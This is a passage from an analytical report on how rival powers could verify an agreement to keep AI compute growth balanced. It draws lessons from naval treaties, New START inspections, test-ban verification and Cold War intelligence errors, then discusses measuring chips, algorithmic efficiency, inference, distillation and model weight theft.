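| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 months | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 months | Never possible |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 12.0 months | 25.5 |
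| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never possible |

The last row is the most worrying for balanced growth, which is a deal between powers of similar strength. This follower is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It can catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12.0 for the original follower, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original price. At half that price, the shortest workable window would be about 3.4 months and an agreement could at least begin.

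A 60:40 split of compute helps only a little. If the smaller power is six months behind and uses the same share of its compute for research, Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion gives a catch-up time of about 5.3 months at the start of a pause and 1.5 months after two years. Cooperation would again be impossible at the original price, and would last about eight months at half that price.

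If the two powers are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the power that cheats ahead, so the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation is never possible at the original price. If the lead must equal 12 months of progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it must equal 18, until month 22.8.

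Gan's threshold is also much looser than Nitze's. At the start of the original example, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, the chance would reach only 49%. A government might accept those odds if it were confident that its rival calculated as Gan assumes. If it also wanted protection from a rival reckless enough to cheat anyway, it would need much cheaper monitoring or a much longer window.

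The threat of retaliation can also fail. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When he replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join the race. Even perfect monitoring then cannot deter the follower until enough safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation is possible only between 6.1 and 10.4 months into the pause.

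Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that every finding is true and public, although false alarms raise the amount of detection an agreement needs. Finally, he treats being overtaken during the pause as losing, which is a strong assumption. In the original example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the end of the capability scale first, so the cheating is not decisive if only finishing first matters.

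Balanced growth would also have two advantages over a pause. The leader would keep advancing, so a cheater would take longer to overtake it. The powers would also negotiate how fast compute grows, which Gan takes as given, and by agreeing to slower growth they could give their inspectors more time. In his example, cooperation ends at month 18.9 when compute doubles every six months, but it would end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three.

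### Does growth make hidden stocks matter less?

Suppose a power declares AI chips equivalent to 5 million H100s and hides another 100,000, or 2% of the declared stock. Under a 60:40 agreement, hiding that much would raise the smaller power's true share only from 40% to 40.5%. If the declared stock triples to 15 million and the hidden stock stays the same, the hidden proportion falls to 0.7%. But if the power keeps hiding two chips for every hundred it declares, it will have hidden 300,000 by the time it declares 15 million, which is still 2%. A fixed hidden stockpile therefore distorts the ratio less as the declared stock grows, while steady diversion from new production distorts it as much as before. Inspectors with limited resources should probably monitor the chip factories first.

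In disarmament, by contrast, inspection has to improve as forces shrink. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, explained why in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). If each side keeps a large force of well-protected missiles, the other cannot destroy it with a few hidden ones. A small hidden force becomes more dangerous as the legal forces get smaller, and a complete ban on missiles would need the most assurance. Wiesner proposed starting with modest cuts and modest inspection, and making deeper cuts as confidence grew.

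Wiesner thought that an attacker might need ten or more missiles to destroy each protected one. If it needs exactly ten and each side may keep 200, a surprise attack takes 2,000 missiles, so a cheat would have to hide 1,800 beyond its permitted 200. If each side may keep only 20, hiding 180 would be enough. He put the uncertainty about existing nuclear stockpiles at 50 to 500 large weapons, so a state might plausibly have had 180 extra warheads but not 1,800. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* describes similar reasoning behind the arms limitation talks that President Johnson proposed and President Nixon carried out. By that reasoning, the permitted total should be large enough that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm it.

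Wiesner's argument, applied in reverse to a balanced-growth agreement, implies that each power could safely overlook larger hidden stocks as the legal ones grew. That holds if power depends on how much compute each side has overall, as it might in an economic contest or a war of attrition, but not if a fixed amount is enough for a decisive breakthrough. A hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents would then be as dangerous beside a legal stock of 15 million as beside one of 5 million, and harder to find, because inspectors would have to account for the total to within 0.7% instead of 2%. Large nuclear plants already have this problem. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

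Wiesner pointed out that inspectors don't have to find everything a cheat has hidden, because finding one or two illegal missiles is enough to expose it. If inspectors had only a 3% chance of finding any given hidden site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 sites. But a power that kept all its illegal chips in one building would have a 97% chance of avoiding detection.

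## What could rivals see of each other under past agreements on ratios and limits?

The closest precedents for a balanced-growth agreement are two interwar naval treaties, because both fixed a ratio between rivals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy set ratios for their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, Germany accepted a fleet 35% the size of Britain's. Governments cheated on both treaties, but each treaty ended because a government openly withdrew.

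### Battleships at five to three

The Washington treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also named the 70 ships that the powers could keep, some only until replacements were ready. The powers had six months to remove the guns, range-finders and radios from most of the others.

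Battleships take years to build, only a few yards can build them, and anyone who can see the harbour can count them. The signatories could therefore monitor each other without inspectors, and even without much intelligence work. The US Office of Naval Intelligence shrank from 324 people in 1918 to 42 in 1920, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank. The office had so little money for naval attachés that their private wealth often mattered more than their qualifications. Even so, historians know of no battleship that a signatory hid while the treaty was in force.

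Weight was harder to check. The powers had agreed to measure "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. As the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out, no ship was ever in this condition. A rival could only estimate the figure from a ship's dimensions and how low it sat in the water. Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. Japan announced them at 8,500 tons, but they ended up at more than 11,000. A rival that discovered a violation didn't necessarily protest. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, British engineers worked out in dry dock that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit, but the British government made no protest.

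The Yamato-class battleships are the most famous example of naval secrecy, but building them broke no treaty. They were the largest battleships ever built, each weighing about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure and carrying 18.1-inch guns. Japan announced in December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and construction of Yamato began in November 1937. Japan had started the design while the limits still applied.

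Japan hid the ships well. It screened the second one, Musashi, with sisal rope at Nagasaki and gave a false calibre for the guns in official documents. In February 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused, so they raised the limit they still observed among themselves to 45,000 tons. They were right to take the refusal as a warning, but they underestimated the ships by almost 20,000 tons. The Americans did not establish the true size of the guns until after the war. Better intelligence would have helped the three governments choose a response, but it could not have saved the treaty, because Japan had already left it.

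The Anglo-German agreement was even closer to balanced growth, because Germany's allowance rose whenever Britain enlarged its fleet. Germany declared the battleships Bismarck and Tirpitz at 35,000 tons each, when both were over 41,000. This was a serious lie about two powerful ships, but the undeclared weight was only about 3% of the roughly 420,000 tons Germany was allowed under the original ratio. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, when the German surface fleet was still well short of 35% of Britain's.

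### What the naval ratio left out

Japan accepted an inferior ratio because it expected to do worse without an agreement. Its negotiators demanded 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading their cables, so Washington knew they would give way. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the Japanese navy's advice to its delegation that Japan could not compete with the United States numerically if the conference failed. The navy was worried about how many ships American yards could build in future, which a count of existing ships would not have shown.

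The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of smaller warships, so competition moved to them. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, describes how Japan took the lead in designing heavy cruisers, which its navy intended as substitutes for battleships. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of planned and existing ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. But the blog calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction, because the powers kept competing in cruisers and submarines. Rivals could see these ships clearly, but most of them did not count towards the ratio until later treaties.

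The balance also shifted because the United States built less than it could have. Its naval construction did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, partly because Congress expected further treaties to limit or scrap any new ships. By September 1941, Japanese planners believed that the United States would overtake them after the following autumn, which gave them a reason to attack first. Costlow partly blames the treaty, but Congress could have built up to the treaty's limit. The Depression and American isolationism probably mattered at least as much. A balanced-growth agreement could fail in the same way if one side saw the ratio changing and decided not to pay for a response.

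### Counting missiles from space

In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Baker explains that they checked each other's numbers without inspections, using satellites and presumably spies. Missile silos don't move, and they take so long to build that a satellite will photograph them many times before they are finished. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

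Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union fitted many of their missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. The number of warheads rose steeply while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

Later treaties added declarations and inspections. START I, signed in 1991, counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type, which gave an upper limit on the total but not always the real number. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile. It allowed the United States and Russia to each deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

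Under New START, the United States and Russia each gave the other a list of its weapons and their locations, then updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and reported when it arrived, so the United States knew where to look with its satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, including one each time an American heavy bomber left the country for more than a day.

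Inspectors then checked samples. In a "Type One" inspection, they arrived at a base at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. "Type Two" inspections covered sites that held only weapons not ready for use. Each country could carry out ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year.

| | START I | New START |
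|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites for American inspectors to cover | 70, in four countries | 35, all in Russia |
| Inspections per site | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen, then America's most senior military officer, as saying that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility as START I. That is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two, which raises New START's total from 18 to 28, or 0.8 per site. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives some support for this count, because one visit could gather information that had sometimes required two visits under START I.

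If Russia had 500 deployed missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 50 of them, inspectors who checked ten at random each year would have about a 65% chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year, and 88% within two. If Russia had overloaded only five, the chance in one year would be about 10%. The system was much better at catching large violations than small ones, which is roughly what American officials meant by adequate verification.

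Under New START, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their allowed inspections in the first treaty year. By October of the second year, the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

The treaty also used simple rules for weapons that were hard to count. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 to 20, so a fleet of 60 bombers added 60 to the official total though it could carry about 1,000. Warheads in storage did not count. Both governments accepted these rules knowing that the official total was useful for comparing forces but did not measure full nuclear strength.

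Baker found no known major failures in the inspection systems of START, New START or the INF Treaty, and those systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Detection did not always lead to a remedy, though. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

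### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but most of its monitoring had stopped by then. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia then stopped the required data exchanges, though both countries said they still observed the limits.

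The limits therefore outlasted the inspections by about six years, but confidence in compliance declined. In early 2025 the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the previous year, though it thought any excess was small. Nuclear forces change slowly enough for old information to remain useful. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 64-fold in the three years between Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry. A similar gap in monitoring would be far more dangerous under a balanced-growth agreement.

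President Trump turned down Russia's offer to keep the main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration objected mainly that the treaty left out China. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that China might reach "parity" within four or five years but didn't explain what he meant by the word, according to SpaceWar's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026). A ratio between two powers is less attractive to both if a third power outside the agreement is expanding its arsenal, and Washington has to rely on its own intelligence to judge how fast China's is growing.

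No new limits or inspections have replaced New START. The United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, they still have an agreement to warn each other of certain missile launches, and their risk reduction centres operate around the clock. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

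In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement did not repeat China's traditional position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with an agreement among all three countries to give notice of missile launches. That would make accidents and false alarms less likely, but it would reveal almost nothing about how many weapons each country had.

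### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept and, as Daley (2026) emphasises in *Proving the Negative*, neither came from seismology. Moscow also had to consider what inspectors might learn during their visits.

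Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year, and five were really secret tests. Three random inspections would have about a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 31% chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but even seven inspections would not come close to certainty. Three inspections might still have deterred a government that feared exposure, but a government convinced that its rival would cheat could have called seven inadequate.

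The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

Opponents of a full nuclear test ban could still point to uncertainty about whether tests would be detected. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and Daley describes how opponents emphasised the assumptions that made this look easiest. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Scientists from several countries then spent two decades developing and testing a better monitoring system, which became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Baker reports that its network of 300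 sensor stations has no known major failures. Much better monitoring has not been enough to resolve the political disagreements, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### A weapons programme inside civilian industry

The worst known failure to detect a violation of an arms control treaty involved the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat became the cover for much of a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

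Western governments had some clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention during the 1980s, but badly underestimated the size of the programme. Detection took about 16 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

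Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what people were doing inside, which mattered more. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Visits did not quickly answer the question either. When British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts denied ever having worked on weapons.

AI has some of the same problem, because a legal data centre can run a forbidden workload. But its owner can't easily disguise its size or electricity demand, so Daley places AI computing somewhere between missile silos and biology. The Soviet programme also never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The breakout time was therefore effectively longer than the 16 years it took to detect the programme, which is why the West survived the delay.

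### How accurate were estimates without an agreement?

In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In June 1961 it estimated that 50 to 100 launchers were in operation. By September it had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number appears to have been four.

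Most of the correction came from photographs by Corona, the first American spy satellites. The satellites took about a year to expose an error that had influenced a presidential election and helped to justify a large American build-up. But they could only photograph what already existed. As the Soviet Union expanded its forces later in the 1960s, American forecasts were often too low, even though the counts of existing silos were good.

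Estimating the resources behind the weapons proved harder. The CIA counted Soviet tanks, aircraft, missiles and troops, worked out what each would cost, and added up the total. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. It had learned that the same forces cost far more roubles than it had thought, largely because Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed.

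In 1983 the CIA corrected its estimates again. It had believed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year, but now concluded that growth had slowed to about 2% after 1976. Over seven years, an error of that size would overstate the final level of spending by about 18%. For years the Soviet government itself published a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles, and in 1989 it admitted to 77 billion, which the CIA still considered too low.

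These errors would cause different problems for a balanced-growth agreement. Overestimating a rival's growth by two or three percentage points a year could make an honest rival look like a cheat and lead to retaliation. The 1976 mistake concerned how much further the Soviet Union could raise defence spending, since a country already spending 12% of its output on defence has less room for an increase than one spending 6%. American analysts counted Soviet weapons fairly well throughout, but they still had to decide how to convert that count into a measure of national strength.

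## What would have to be measured to tell whether growth is balanced?

A balanced-growth agreement would raise a harder version of the CIA's problem, because it would require converting more kinds of resource into a measure of strength, including several that have no physical form. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that AI affects deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to events. Inspectors can count warships and power stations but not good judgement. A comparison of the great powers published by the US National Defense University's NDU Press starts with states' physical resources and also considers how well states can use them.

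### The resources that matter

An agreement would probably have to cover at least seven things:

| Resource | How fast it can change | How it becomes power | Do civilian and military forms look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Months to add many more, hours to give them a new task | They train and run AI systems | Yes |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory, less to raise its output | It determines next year's stock | Yes |
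| Electricity | Years to build power stations, much less to divert supply | It runs chips and factories | Yes |
| Industrial and robot output | Months to years, perhaps faster once robots build robots | It yields wealth, weapons and more factories | Mostly, until final assembly |
| Algorithms | Overnight, once someone has the idea | They get more out of the same chips | Yes |
| Model capabilities | Days, when a developer finishes or steals a model | Models do research, hacking and other intellectual work | Yes |
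| Military forces that use AI | Weeks for software, years for ships and aircraft | They can coerce a rival directly | The weapons differ, but the software may not |

Even a count of physical items can quickly go out of date. According to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the past 12 months would account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A perfect count of the world's AI chips would therefore cover only 40% of the total computing power sold by a year later.

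Electricity supply changes more slowly and limits how many chips can run, but it only loosely indicates how much computation they can do. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a training run's size). The computation varies by a factor of 30 while the power varies by a factor of 5, because computation also depends on the efficiency of the chips and the length of the run.

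Military strength can change while a state's weapons inventory stays the same. Anthropic expects that when a new model gets better at targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it could deploy it within weeks. Drones would take longer to build, but a state that already had them could use the model to improve its forces without adding more.

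Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that counting and capping cannot work for AI. They point out that one model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and part of a protein design in a day without any change an inspector could see. They also claim that nobody can inspect or limit computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers or electricity. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article. The argument is convincing about models but much less so about chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would be pointless if nobody could track hardware, though they show that enforcement is leaky.

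### Agreeing on an exchange rate

Even if the parties could measure everything in the table, they would still have to decide how many robots are worth one chip to tell whether a 60:40 balance had shifted. Economists call this the index problem, and governments already face a version of it with nuclear weapons.

Specialists compare military forces through "net assessment", which looks at how each side's strengths and weaknesses bear on the other's. The Hudson Institute's *Beyond the Nuclear Balance* does this for the United States, Russia and China. The American arsenal relies heavily on submarines, while Russia and China rely more on land-based missiles. Submarines are harder to find, but they need long maintenance periods and concentrate many warheads in one vessel. If better sensors made submarines easier to find, the American force would lose some of its value even if nobody built a new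 weapon. The number of warheads a state needs also depends on its opponent. Russia has about a tenth of China's population and a far smaller industrial base, so an American force large enough to threaten Russia with destruction might be too small to do the same to China.

There is no formula for making these comparisons, and Hudson Institute acknowledges that its assessment relies heavily on professional judgement. China, and perhaps Russia, appears to think the balance is less favourable to itself than the American assessment implies. Two governments could therefore agree on every number in an inventory and still disagree about who was ahead.

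A power's share of total capability can depend heavily on how its resources are weighted. In a toy example, power A has 80 units of compute and 30 units of robot output, and power B has 20 and 70. If a unit of each counts equally, A has 55% of the total. A's share rises to 67.5% if compute counts three times as much as robot output, and falls to 42.5% if robot output counts three times as much as compute. Each power would therefore argue for giving more weight to the resource in which it leads.

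Growth makes this worse. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year for both powers and robot output grows by 20%, after two years A still has 80% of the compute and 30% of the robots, but its share of the total under the original equal weights has risen from 55% to 71%. The parties could avoid this drift by multiplying the two figures and taking the square root, instead of adding them. A's share would then stay at 57% as long as neither side gained on the other in either resource. But this formula gives a power with plenty of chips and no robots a score of zero, and the result still depends on the weights. If compute gets three-quarters of the weight, A's share becomes 70%.

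During negotiations, a power wants the index to give the most weight to whatever it has most of, because that supports its claim to a larger share. Once it has signed, it wants the index to leave out whatever it is adding fastest. It could also comply with the index while spending on resources that are given little weight, as the naval powers did when they turned from battleships to cruisers.

Setting a separate ratio for each resource would remove the need for an exchange rate between them, but it would preserve each country's weaknesses. The United States would have to stay behind in robots and China in chips, which neither is likely to accept. Forethought suggests a more modest deal could cover only certain kinds of resources. Compliance would be easier to measure, but the excluded resources would have to be too limited to change the balance by themselves.

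### Why chips are the leading candidate

Compute is the obvious resource to measure, since AI depends on it and chips are comparatively easy to trace. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that compute should be the main unit of measurement in the technological competition between the United States and China. Anthropic similarly argues that most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute, and that better algorithms don't replace compute because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, but the point about experiments is plausible on its own.

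Compute is also hard to reduce to a single number, because the ratio between the United States and China depends on what is counted. CSIS forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It also compared 8,840 exaflops at five American AI labs with a Chinese target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network, a ratio of about 30 to 1. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) The first ratio treats a weak chip as equal to a strong one, and the second compares private labs with a government network. Anthropic cites an analysis of production in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which is 25 to 1 and then 50 to 1. Inspectors would need to know which of these ratios the agreement meant before they could work out how to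 count the chips.

The parties would also have to decide which country each chip counts toward. CSIS's total for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If the agreement counted chips by location, China could expand its research by using chips abroad without touching its allowance. Counting them by user would use up part of China's allowance on computing power that a host government could cut off in a crisis.

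CSIS thinks China only needs to gather enough chips in one place for at least one Chinese lab to match the best American ones, so it does not consider national totals decisive. It judged that China could already assemble about 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training cluster at the time, despite having far fewer chips in total. It expects this to get harder, because a single leading model may need millions of chips by 2030. An agreement based on compute would therefore have to track how each side concentrated its chips as well as how many it had.

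### Equal chips, unequal strength

A better algorithm lets a developer build an equally capable model with fewer chips. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose two powers each have a million H100-equivalents. Over a year, one improves its efficiency sixfold and the other threefold. They can now do what would have taken 6 million and 3 million chips with last year's methods. A 2:1 gap has opened without either power buying, moving or hiding a chip, and another year at the same rates would make it 4:1.

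The same difference would upset a 60:40 agreement even faster. If the smaller power were the one improving sixfold, its effective compute would double relative to its rival's every year. It would catch up in ln(1.5)/ln(2) years, or about seven months. In the earlier example, a power that cheated by growing 120% a year instead of 100% took more than four years to catch up.

It isn't clear that gains in efficiency should count as cheating. An agreement that ignored efficiency could let the balance shift while both sides complied, but including it would require governments to reveal some of their most valuable secrets and might penalise a country for having better researchers.

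Efficiency contributes too much to AI progress to leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year and that efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, efficiency would account for between 30% and 53% of the growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates the combined growth at 10-fold a year. Better chips contribute only about 1.5-fold per dollar spent, and the rest comes from higher spending and better algorithms.

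### How fast does efficiency improve?

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by the researcher Anson Ho. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, illustrate where the uncertainty comes from. Benchmarks are standard tests of AI models, and most of them become too easy within months or years. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

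C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used a single training recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

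But the estimate depends heavily on k. It is about 4-fold a year with the LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20 and about 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. When statistical error is also included, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

Other studies measure somewhat different things:

| Source | What it measures | Improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | About 1.6-fold |
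| Ho and colleagues' earlier study (2024) | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute needed to match an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold |

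The earlier figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* excludes improvements in data, which Ho suspects account for most of the gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of using models rather than the cost of training them.

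The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year in a subjectively weighted average. Both figures include the benefits of imitation, so they describe a follower better than a leader. For the following year, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

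The parties need to know whether one side's efficiency is improving faster than the other's, not how fast efficiency is improving in general. If both use the same published methods, even a tenfold error in the general rate leaves their ratio unchanged. But most of the studies pool models from many developers, so they are little help in measuring differences between countries. Ho admits that his earlier statistical model assumed every lab had equally good software at any given time, which he calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have inflated the estimate by as much as nine times.

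The source of algorithmic gains also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer that modern language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Ho describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds at much larger scales, a power with few chips can't get the full benefit of the best algorithms, and a chip count becomes a better guide to strength. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale to which the paper extrapolates.

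Old estimates of a rival's hidden chips also become less reassuring as AI training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute requirements could eventually allow dangerous training runs on small, unmonitored clusters, or even on a single consumer chip. A hidden stock of chips too small for a decisive breakthrough one year could therefore be large enough the next.

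### Inference, distillation and theft

A count based on the size of training runs would also miss the compute used for inference, which means running a model after it is trained. Models often give better answers with more inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate from Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut inference compute by about a factor of 10. A power that faced a limit on training could therefore train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. Counting all chips would close that loophole, but a power could still switch chips from commercial work to weapons work within a day.

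Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, creates a larger problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute, according to Ho. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If it is right, part of what Americans spend on training also raises China's capabilities. A ledger of chips would record that spending but not China's gain.

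Stealing the weights would be quicker still. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would get the result of the whole training run, but would still need chips to use the model widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists security against such theft among the preparations that governments would have to begin early. But strong security would have a drawback for a balanced-growth agreement, because leaks of ideas and models make either side less likely to build a large secret lead in software.

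The powers could compare the AI models themselves instead of the inputs, but the result would again depend on the test. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall capability index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, even though the models would be the same.

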